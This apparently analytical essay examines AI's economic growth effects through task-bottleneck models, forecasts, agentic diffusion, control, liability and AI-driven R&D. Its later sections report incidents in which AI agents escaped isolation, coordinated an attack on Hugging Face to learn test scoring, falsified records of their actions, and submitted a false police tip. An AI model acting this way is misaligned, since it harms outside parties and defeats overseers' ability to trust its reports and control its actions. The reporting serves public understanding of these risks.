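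*Y = [s × a^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s) × b^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))*

*Y* is total output, *a* is the amount of work done on the automated tasks and *b* the amount done on the others, all measured so that today's level is 1. The share of today's spending that goes on the automated tasks is *s*. If σ is 0.5, both exponents are −1 and the function becomes much simpler:

*Y = 1 ÷ (s/a + (1−s)/b)*

Suppose AI does half of all tasks for free and in unlimited amounts. Then *s/a* falls to zero and output is 1 ÷ 0.5, or twice today's level. If everyone who did those tasks moves to the other half, *b* rises to 2 and output quadruples. If AI automates 95% of tasks, output rises 20-fold, or 400-fold if the displaced workers all move to the remaining 5%.

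The table gives the highest possible output, as a multiple of today's, for two values of σ.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.5, displaced workers idle | σ = 0.5, all move to other tasks | σ = 0.3, displaced workers idle | σ = 0.3, all move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

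Only full automation removes the limit, because any remaining task, however small, keeps the sum in the brackets from reaching zero. Two people who expect AI to do 95% and 100% of tasks nearly agree about its abilities but disagree about whether output has a ceiling. Automating the last few tasks also raises the ceiling most. With σ at 0.5 and all displaced workers moving to the remaining tasks, automating the first half of all tasks raises the ceiling fourfold, while going from 95% to 99% raises it 25-fold.

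Once AI has automated a task, better AI for that task adds much less to total output. If AI raises the output of half of all tasks tenfold and no workers switch tasks, total output rises by 82%. Raising the output of those tasks a thousandfold instead would increase total output only 10% further.

Growth can still be fast under a ceiling. An economy that grew 400-fold in 20 years would be growing by 35% a year. To forecast modest growth, an economist also has to assume that AI leaves well over 5% of tasks undone, that automation is slow, that σ is low, or that displaced workers can't move.

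American figures give a more realistic case. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, put labour's share of national income at 60%. Cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, employ 62.4% of workers, so their tasks account for about 37% of all spending. If AI did all this work at no cost, with σ at 0.5 and no new buildings or machines, output would rise by 60% if the displaced workers stayed idle and roughly double if they all found other jobs. Spread over 15 years, these gains would add 3 to 5 percentage points to annual growth. The extra growth would end once AI had taken over the last cognitive task.

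### How easily one task replaces another

Results like these depend heavily on σ. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. If nobody moves, the formula above gives 19% when σ is 0.2 and 100% when σ is 0.5. If σ were above 1, no task would be essential and there would be no ceiling.

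Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, chose 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks. They rely partly on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks should be lower than this because firms can also replace labour by handing whole tasks to machines. They also point out that the share of US business income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though chips now hold 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, that share would have risen as computing became cheaper.

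Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5 and note that some estimates are above 1. All of these estimates come from machines that could take over only narrow tasks. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, remarks that a growth economist would have recognised every building block of Jones and Tonetti's model ten years ago, so the model is unlikely to change an optimist's mind. With enough time, firms might find ways around a scarce task, as builders do when they order prefabricated walls because bricklayers are hard to find. That could make σ higher over twenty years than over two.

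The economist Pascual Restrepo adds that people may keep doing tasks that growth does not depend on. He calls this work supplementary and distinguishes it from bottleneck work, without which output cannot keep expanding. If diners prefer human waiters, for example, waiting tables may remain a human job without holding back the production of steel or medicine. Counting the tasks that AI can't do therefore overstates the number of bottlenecks.

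History supports the claim that extending automation to new tasks matters more than improving it in old ones. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also estimate that 87% of the growth in American businesses' efficiency from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if those businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950. The 87% is a rough figure because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research how much firms automated in each period, a method they call "heroic".

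### Which bottlenecks more intelligence would relieve

Physical work may be the largest category of work that AI cannot speed up. Korinek and colleagues leave robots out of their scenarios, which is the main reason the scenarios end in 2030. Better AI could improve a robot's design and its control of its hands, but factories would still have to build the robots. Suppose a country needs 60 million robots and makes 1 million in the first year. If production doubles every year, the country has enough after six years. If production grows by 20% a year, it takes about 14 years. AI could shorten this by designing factories that are quicker to build, and robots could shorten it further by building the factories.

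Experiments limit research in a similar way, much more in some fields than in others. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports an estimate by Alex Imas and co-authors that if AI took on the non-physical part of research, output would double in some fields and rise 15-fold in computer science and statistics. Better reasoning can reduce the number of experiments a laboratory needs by ruling out bad ideas or replacing some tests with simulations, but it can't shorten an experiment that has to wait for mice to age. In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, AI raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, partly because physical tasks hold research back and partly because a larger research budget takes decades to have its full effect. They call this a lower bound because their model leaves out the possibility that research speeds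 up automation.

Energy and materials limit AI directly, because even "free" cognitive work runs on computers that somebody has to build and power. In the extreme scenario, the economy has 56% more capital in 2030 than it would have had without AI, and this extra capital accounts for about half of that year's growth. Korinek and colleagues assume that investors would supply more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would allow, because much of it would be computing equipment financed from around the world. Their model doesn't separately limit electricity. AI can't create more land, though it could reduce the energy each task takes and find better sites for power stations.

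A permit can take years even when the paperwork is perfect. AI might complete an application in an hour and help officials read it, which would shorten the wait where officials are overworked. It would help much less where the delay comes from public hearings, lawsuits or opposition from neighbours. Governments could already shorten many of these delays without AI, so whether they do is mainly a political question. A country that shortened them could build data centres and robot factories much faster than its rivals.

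Better AI can't remove a bottleneck that exists because customers want a person to provide the service. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to move towards a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because of who provides them. This shift could slow measured growth even if nothing else did, because statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. If 20% of spending goes on automated products whose output grows by 30% a year, and the rest goes on human services whose output doesn't grow, total output grows by 6% a year. As the share spent on human services rises, total growth slows, even though nobody has become worse off.

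Demand could also be a bottleneck. In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than without AI but total labour income is only 0.5% higher, so nearly all the gain goes to owners of capital. In the Bank for International Settlements working paper *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) warns that large-scale automation would raise investment's share of output, and that a shrinking consumer market could deprive AI developers of returns. Smarter AI would not increase demand, but government transfers could. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers of about 9% of GDP would keep cognitive workers' incomes where they would have been without AI. Capital owners might also spend more, so automation would not necessarily weaken demand.

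### The forecasts and their assumptions

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, a difference that would amount to nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035 (Shenk, 2026, *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*). Most official and academic forecasts are near the bottom of the range. The OECD estimates that AI will add between 0.2 and 1.3 points to annual labour productivity growth in the G7 countries (Conversable Economist, 2026, *AI and future growth*). The economist Carl Benedikt Frey is also cautious. He told MoneyWeek that new technology, including AI, does not necessarily boost productivity (Partridge, 2026, *Carl Benedikt Frey*).

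*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, successful forecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year. The experts forecast annual growth of 3.5% by 2050 when asked to assume extremely rapid progress in AI by 2030, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

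Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth of 4 to 5% a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, but stress that this is not a forecast. They recommend thinking about levels of income before growth rates. Growth of 4.7% a year doubles income in 15 years, which most people would regard as an enormous change. Growth of 16.6% a year multiplies income by ten in 15 years and by a hundred in 30.

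The highest figures in the table below come partly from GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in GATE can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks.

| Forecast or scenario | Annual GDP growth | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 2.4% in 2030 | AI performs 4% of tasks |
| Survey median | 2.5% | substantial advances in AI by 2030 |
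| Jones and Tonetti, historical pace | 2.5% by 2075 | automation continues much as before |
| Survey, rapid progress | 3.5% by 2050 | by 2030 AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% for 10–15 years | at least one condition for faster growth fails |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 5.4% in 2030 | AI performs 12% of tasks |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 15.4% in 2030 | AI performs 30% of tasks |
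| GATE, default settings | over 20% | AI has automated 30% of tasks |
| Jones and Tonetti, computing pace | unlimited around 2060 | the whole economy automates like the computer industry |

Charles Jones co-wrote both the paper with growth of 2.5% in 2075 and the one with growth of 15.4% in 2030. Both models include bottlenecks, and they differ mainly in how fast AI takes over tasks. In the extreme scenario, AI's share of tasks rises from 1.4% in mid-2026 to 30% at the start of 2030. Korinek and colleagues attach no probability to this scenario. GATE links a similar degree of automation to similarly fast growth, so these economists disagree more about when automation will happen than about what it would do.

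The survey experts' forecast is harder to reconcile with the others. They assumed AI that could do many physical tasks better than people, which goes beyond the extreme scenario, and still forecast growth of only 3.5%. Their reasons probably include slow adoption. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, also reports that some economists expected ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of AI infrastructure to offset part of the gain. Even so, a rise of only one percentage point from such capable AI implies either very tight bottlenecks or very slow diffusion, and the forecast is for 2050, which leaves plenty of time for diffusion.

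### The case for explosive growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who have both worked at Epoch AI, argue that AI able to replace human labour broadly could plausibly make growth about ten times as fast. Normally a firm that keeps buying machines gains less from each new one, because it runs out of people to use them. If machines can do all the work, this limit disappears, and the economy can use its output to build more machines, which produce more output. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found none decisive, but they also thought high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted.

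A simple version of the argument has output proportional to capital. Growth is then:

*growth = share of output invested ÷ capital needed per unit of yearly output − depreciation*

Korinek and colleagues put the American capital stock at 3.5 times yearly output and depreciation at 5% a year. If a quarter of output is invested, the economy grows only about 2% a year, even if machines do all the work. If better machines reduce the capital stock needed to one times yearly output, growth rises to 20%. Explosive growth therefore requires machines that can do every essential task and are cheap relative to what they produce. Computers running AI might become cheap enough before robots do.

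Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such projections need output to rise exactly in proportion to capital. If production depends on any scarce input that machines can't replace, such as land, each addition to capital yields a little less than the last. This matters a lot in the very long run but much less over a few decades. If doubling capital raised output by 87% instead of 100%, ten doublings would still raise output about 500-fold.

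Past growth gives some support to both sides. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a published debate, Besiroglu points out that growth accelerated after the invention of farming and after the industrial revolution, and that poorer countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10% a year. Economists in the survey replied that no developed economy has sustained such growth. Catching up is easier because the technology already exists, but these countries still had to build factories, power stations and roads. Their growth suggests that construction need not hold growth below 10%, but it is weak evidence of how fast a leading economy can invent things.

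Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in theory, and they expect AI's abilities to keep growing very fast, but they doubt that all the conditions for explosive growth will hold in practice. AI would have to automate work quickly throughout the economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on what it automates. The output would need buyers, and firms would have to be willing to invest. Automated research would have to make technology advance explosively, and the damage from AI-driven cyberattacks would have to stay limited.

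Moll and Imas's last condition may not be necessary, at least for a few years. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4% even though AI hardly speeds up the discovery of new ideas. But that growth comes from a burst of automation, and it could not last once AI had taken over all cognitive work, unless robots or faster research sustained it. The first two conditions therefore matter more for the next decade.

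Advocates of fast growth reply that economists assume automation will come too late. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor notes that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, but expects at least 30% by then because they think automation will happen sooner than Jones imagines. Epoch AI found that growth in the GATE model exceeds 30% a year only once AI has automated about 50 to 70% of tasks.

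Some of the people involved have bet on the outcome, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, staked $60,000 that US GDP per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it would not. At those odds, the first group gains on average if the chance of such growth is above 20%, so its members don't have to think it likely.

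### Slow growth and fast shifts in power

GDP measures a capability by what people pay for it, which can be a poor guide to how much power it gives its owner. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between software and other inputs is 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. But a government with AI that could find flaws in any program might be able to read its rivals' communications or shut down their power grids if their AI could not do the same. The atomic bomb changed relations between states in 1945 without adding noticeably to any country's economic output.

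Bottlenecks may make such an attack more damaging. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because breaking one link can be enough to stop everything that depends on it. AI would have to improve almost every essential task to raise a country's output tenfold, but an attacker might be able to cut output sharply just by disabling the payment system. AI could therefore weaken its owner's rival within days, even if it took decades to make its owner richer.

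Power could also shift within a country while growth stayed in single digits. In the scenario with growth of 5.4%, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 56% in four years, almost as much as it fell in the United States in the four decades after 1980. That share would go to owners of capital, giving them more money to spend on politics.

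## AI that acts as an agent rather than a tool

Steam engines, electric motors and computers spread only as people decided to use them. Much of the argument for slow diffusion is about why people took so long to decide, and then still longer to use the technology well. AI that acted on its own initiative might not face these delays.

### Tools, drop-in workers and strategic agents

A strategic agent is a system that pursues goals over time, considers how other people and systems will act, and chooses its own means. It need not be conscious, and a person may have set its goal. Suppose a firm wants to spend less on supplies. An automated tool compares the prices of suppliers the firm has picked. A drop-in worker does the purchasing manager's job and negotiates within the firm's usual rules. A strategic agent might discover that the main supplier is short of cash, offer to pay early for a discount,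 and hire a freelancer to inspect the goods.

| | Automated tool | Drop-in worker | Strategic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds a use for it | the user | the employer | often the agent itself |
| Who chooses the method | the designer | the worker, within the job | the agent |
| What it does at an obstacle | stops or fails | asks the manager | looks for another way |

The same model could play all three roles, depending on its instructions and what it can access. In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) similarly distinguish automated systems, which take over particular tasks, from agentic ones, which help to select, order and check economic actions. A firm can therefore use a lot of AI without delegating any real decisions to it. Gondauri and Batiashvili gathered figures on AI investment, business adoption, robots and electricity, but concede that none of these directly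 measures full delegation.

### Diffusion without a user who decides

Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute defines adoption as a decision. That definition fits both a tool and a drop-in worker, because an employer still has to hire the worker. A strategic agent could change how the decision comes about, or make it unnecessary.

American manufacturers took decades to learn that electric motors were most useful when each machine had its own. An AI agent with access to a factory's records could look for such improvements itself and test them in a simulation. Someone would still have to give it that access and pay for the rebuilding.

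Agents might also persuade hesitant people to adopt AI. A sales representative can visit a few firms a day, but copies of an agent could contact every firm in a country in a week and answer each one's objections. In case studies on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes models that acted on their own motivation against a user's instructions, in some cases by steering a human coworker. These cases are evidence that models sometimes try to influence people, but they don't show that models are good at it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuasion, such agents would work like a very large sales force and could speed up adoption but not force it.

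An agent with a budget could pay for whatever it can't do itself. It could rent computers or hire an electrician, though the electrician would still work at human speed.

Letting agents run firms would most reduce the number of people who have to decide to adopt AI. Suppose a country has 10,000 accounting firms. In ordinary diffusion, AI does most of the country's bookkeeping only after thousands of those firms have decided to use it and reorganised. If an investor instead lets an agent run one new accounting company, only the investor has to decide to use AI. Clients only have to choose a cheaper accountant and may not care how it does the work, though the company would still need to win their trust. This goes further than building new firms around AI, because human managers would no longer set the pace.

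Finally, an agent that acts without permission can affect an organisation that never adopted it.

AI agents would shorten the time firms spend searching and deciding, but would do much less to shorten the rest of the adoption lag. If a firm needs three years to discover the best use of a technology, two to decide to adopt it and five to build what it needs, an agent that cut the first two stages to a few months would still leave a lag of more than five years. In bookkeeping, where there is little to build, it might leave almost no lag.

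### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor object that an AI can do these things only if people let it. *AGI is not a milestone* defines capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to change the environment. Capability is a property of the AI system, while power depends on what people connect the system to. For example, a model that knows everything about banking can't transfer money until it has access to an account.

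Narayanan and Kapoor criticise Dario Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" for mixing capability with autonomy. He begins with abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing very good novels, then lists things that people would have to permit, such as ordering materials and giving directions to humans. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep increasing, but they think people can withhold autonomy at any level of capability. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they describe a future in which working with AI and controlling it become a growing part of people's jobs.

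The distinction between capability and power explains how a brilliant AI could have little effect on the world. But some capabilities are also ways of getting power. An AI that is very good at finding flaws in software may get into computers that nobody connected it to, and a very persuasive one may talk somebody into connecting it. An AI's power therefore depends both on how much people mean to give it and on how well their defences withstand its abilities.

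The objection therefore assumes that the people who deploy AI can keep it within limits, that competition does not push them to relax those limits, and that AI can't gain power that nobody gave it.

### Whether people can keep AI within limits

Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to supervise AI, partly because they think business incentives have already led firms to supervise self-driving cars and AI assistants. California later barred Waymo from freeways, which is an example of a government taking power away from a capable machine.

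A firm has less incentive to supervise an AI agent when other people bear the harm it causes. Suppose that supervision costs the firm $100,000 a year and prevents losses of $60,000 to the firm and $200,000 to everyone else. Society as a whole gains $160,000 a year from the supervision, but the firm saves $40,000 by dropping it, unless the law makes the firm pay for the harm to others.

Supervisors must also understand what they supervise. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. People might then still have the right to overrule AI but not know when to use it.

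### What competition does to restraint

Competition can encourage restraint when customers abandon a firm whose AI makes mistakes, but it can discourage restraint when careless firms get ahead. OpenAI's recent conduct gives some support to both possibilities. In September, after an agent got out of a closed-off training environment, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the company says it did so "at a real competitive cost". A leading company can evidently hold back for a while, but OpenAI now wants all AI laboratories to accept shared limits so that cautious ones are not left behind.

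Under this proposal, laboratories would have to show they had enough safeguards before their models passed each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. OpenAI has not explained who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also observe that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. That stake might make a government reluctant to enforce a limit on its own companies.

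Military competition makes restraint even harder. In February, Amodei said that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be necessary to defend democracy if adversaries deploy them first (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). By that reasoning, one government's decision to give AI power could force its rivals to do the same.

*Keep The Future Human*, which opposes the current course of AI development, goes much further and predicts that people will "lose (or cede) control" to AI. The September pause is a reason to doubt that this is inevitable. But one company chose that pause and could end it at any time, so it is weak evidence that restraint will last for decades.

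### Agents that acted without permission

Events in 2026 tested the premise that AI can't gain power without being asked to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a large test OpenAI ran that July to measure its models' cybersecurity skills. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

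The agents that started looking for a way to cheat had usually received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal answers. No one had told them to attack it, and agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

The agents' behaviour fits the definition of a strategic agent fairly well. They worked towards a goal for several days and planned around what they expected the scoring system to check, although their expectations were partly wrong. One agent assigned work to many others, some of which delegated work themselves. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Together they did things that METR judged they could not have done alone.

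The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated. This is also a problem for the first premise, because people who supervise agents depend on such records. METR's data did not include all of the activity, and its investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

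The agents' attack wound down after many of their runs ended on July 12, so they still depended on computers that OpenAI controlled. But one of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one people get.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases, in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, exploited a software flaw and got around restrictions on data. Anthropic considers the impact minimal. In one case, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them almost three months later, and then found that their website had marked the tip as spam, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic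 calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. An employer might value some persistence in a drop-in worker.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Few users would create those conditions, so it's hard to say how common such actions would be in ordinary use.

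Anthropic assessed a group of earlier incidents and found that Claude had kept to its assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence. The company therefore thinks similar incidents are unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. However, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers edited one record to make it clearer that the target was real, so confusion about whether it was in a simulation can't be the whole explanation.

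### What the incidents mean for diffusion

These cases refute the strongest version of the third premise, since the agents did things that the people running them had not asked for or approved. A weaker version could still be true, because none of the agents is known to have held lasting control of money or computers.

The incidents show that AI can affect an organisation without its consent, which the theory of diffusion does not cover. They are not examples of economic diffusion, because neither Hugging Face nor the Philadelphia police had adopted the AI that affected them, and neither became more productive.

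These incidents are also hard to reconcile with another part of Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that AI's risks arise in deployment, but most of these incidents happened while companies were still testing their models. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that connecting an agent to the internet already counts as deployment. But by that definition, a single laboratory can deploy AI with large effects before any customer has seen it.

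People responded by giving models less power, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Besides OpenAI's pause, the AI Security Institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. But so far, people have tightened the limits after incidents small enough to recover from.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

AI could gain power without seizing it if people gave it away. In November, Mills reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, and in many cases should. She also collected earlier remarks by Amodei, who had said that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decided less well.

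Rival executives objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". According to Castro, Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He argued that Axios, which published Mills's report, had confused AI that governs society with AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by the report.

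The executives' stated positions are closer than the quarrel suggests. All of them say people should stay in control, and all their companies sell AI that does increasingly complex work. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they talked about human control while changing little about what they built.

His distinction between governing and completing a task is clear for a single car journey, but less clear when AI takes on one task after another. A hospital might let AI assign beds, then schedule operations, then decide which departments get more staff. Each step could be sensible if the AI makes better decisions than the managers, yet nobody would ever have decided that AI should run the hospital. Supporters of delegation make a similar argument about cars, that people should drive far less once statistics show that self-driving cars are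 safer.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks much of the industry expects AI to take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He calls this a "silent consensus" and says people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). If Ball is right about his colleagues, the second premise is doubtful, because people who consider a handover inevitable have less reason to make sacrifices to resist it.

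Delegation of this kind is still adoption, so the theory of slow diffusion applies at first, when each hospital has to decide whether to trust the AI. Later steps may come faster because the AI already has the data and the staff are used to following its advice, but politics could slow them. Amodei himself said that deployment may need to slow or stop where automation threatens severe job losses.

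### Personhood, property and liability

Even if AI agents could act alone, the law could make them spread as slowly as earlier technologies did. An AI system is not a legal person, so an agent that runs a business needs a person or company to own its property and sign its contracts.

Property law slows agents less than it may seem to, because an agent can act through a company, which is already a legal person with its own bank account. Where the law requires human directors, they can approve whatever the agent proposes. Every lawful agent therefore needs somebody behind it, but one willing owner is enough, whereas ordinary diffusion needs thousands of willing users. The law would stop the agent from building up wealth of its own, but its owner could still become very rich.

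Liability restrains owners more, if they can pay for the harm their agents cause. Suppose a company earns $1 million a year from an agent that has a 3% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm. The average harm is $1.5 million a year, so owners who had to pay for all of it would supervise the agent more closely or switch it off. But a company with only $2 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its average loss is $60,000 a year and it keeps running the agent.

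A government could close this gap by requiring insurance for the full $50 million. Insurers would want evidence before they offered a low price. To be 95% confident that the yearly chance of such an accident was below 1%, an insurer would need about 300 company-years without one. Three hundred companies could supply that in a year, but not if they all used the same model, because one hidden flaw could then affect them all at once. Compulsory insurance might delay AI-run firms by some years, but hardly by the decades that electricity took to spread.

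The delay would be longest where the law requires a licensed person to make a decision, as it often does in medicine, and shortest in fields that need no licence, such as software. Countries could also compete for AI-run firms by relaxing their rules, although these firms would still have to obey the law wherever their customers lived.

None of these rules stops an agent that acts without its owner's approval. A court can make the owner pay afterwards, but only if somebody notices what happened and can trace it. The Philadelphia police could do neither until Anthropic told them. The White House now requires disclosure (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*), but a company can disclose only what it has detected.

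## AI research, where the inventor is also the first user

AI companies use their own models to develop the next ones, and they need less preparation to adopt AI than any other kind of firm. If AI makes the next model better or speeds up its development, that model can help develop the one after it. One company could therefore pull away from its rivals before AI has changed much in the wider economy.

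### Why laboratories have the shortest adoption lag

An AI laboratory avoids most of the delays that factory owners faced when they electrified. Its staff built the tool, so they know where it fails. Most of their work is software, which an agent can read, change and run. They can check much of the output automatically, for example by testing whether a new training method raises a model's score. And they don't need anyone's permission to let AI design an experiment.

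Laboratories can also use a model before anyone else can buy it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones, and use perhaps 10,000 times as much computing power on them as ordinary customers do. The number is a rough guess, but a company that owns the computers can run experiments that its customers can't afford.

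Competition gives laboratories a strong reason to move quickly. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, describes "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, as Anthropic's core business plan. The prospectus warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

Laboratories still have to reorganise somewhat. In a later version of the prospectus, Anthropic warns that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of the work. Its safety policy includes plans to record critical development activity and have AI monitor it. These measures are complementary investment, but a company that makes its own monitoring software can probably complete such investment sooner than a hospital could.

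### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

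Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The table gives the rate of improvement since October 2025 as a multiple of the earlier rate.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
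| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Every analysis found some acceleration, but the lowest estimate is too small to matter much. METR's figure is lower when it includes all developers, and it suggests two possible reasons. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The choice of models also affects the estimate. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the results for public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

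METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training is not the cause, but it thinks other factors contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. One candidate is a new method, the training of reasoning models. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, apparently because of these models, which made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as others. They can hardly explain all of METR's result, since Anthropic already had reasoning models during part of the earlier period. But an acceleration that began with a new method need not continue the way one driven by AI labour might.

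Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. More seriously, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's own team disagreed about some of it.

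The estimate also covers only tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, so it may overstate overall progress. METR reports that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

### A threshold met by expectation

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. To meet it, the company must "observe or expect" two years' worth of progress in one year, compared with the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much and with the pace it would expect without AI's help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

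On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think had met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covered only that model, while the statement to investors was about the company's research as a whole.

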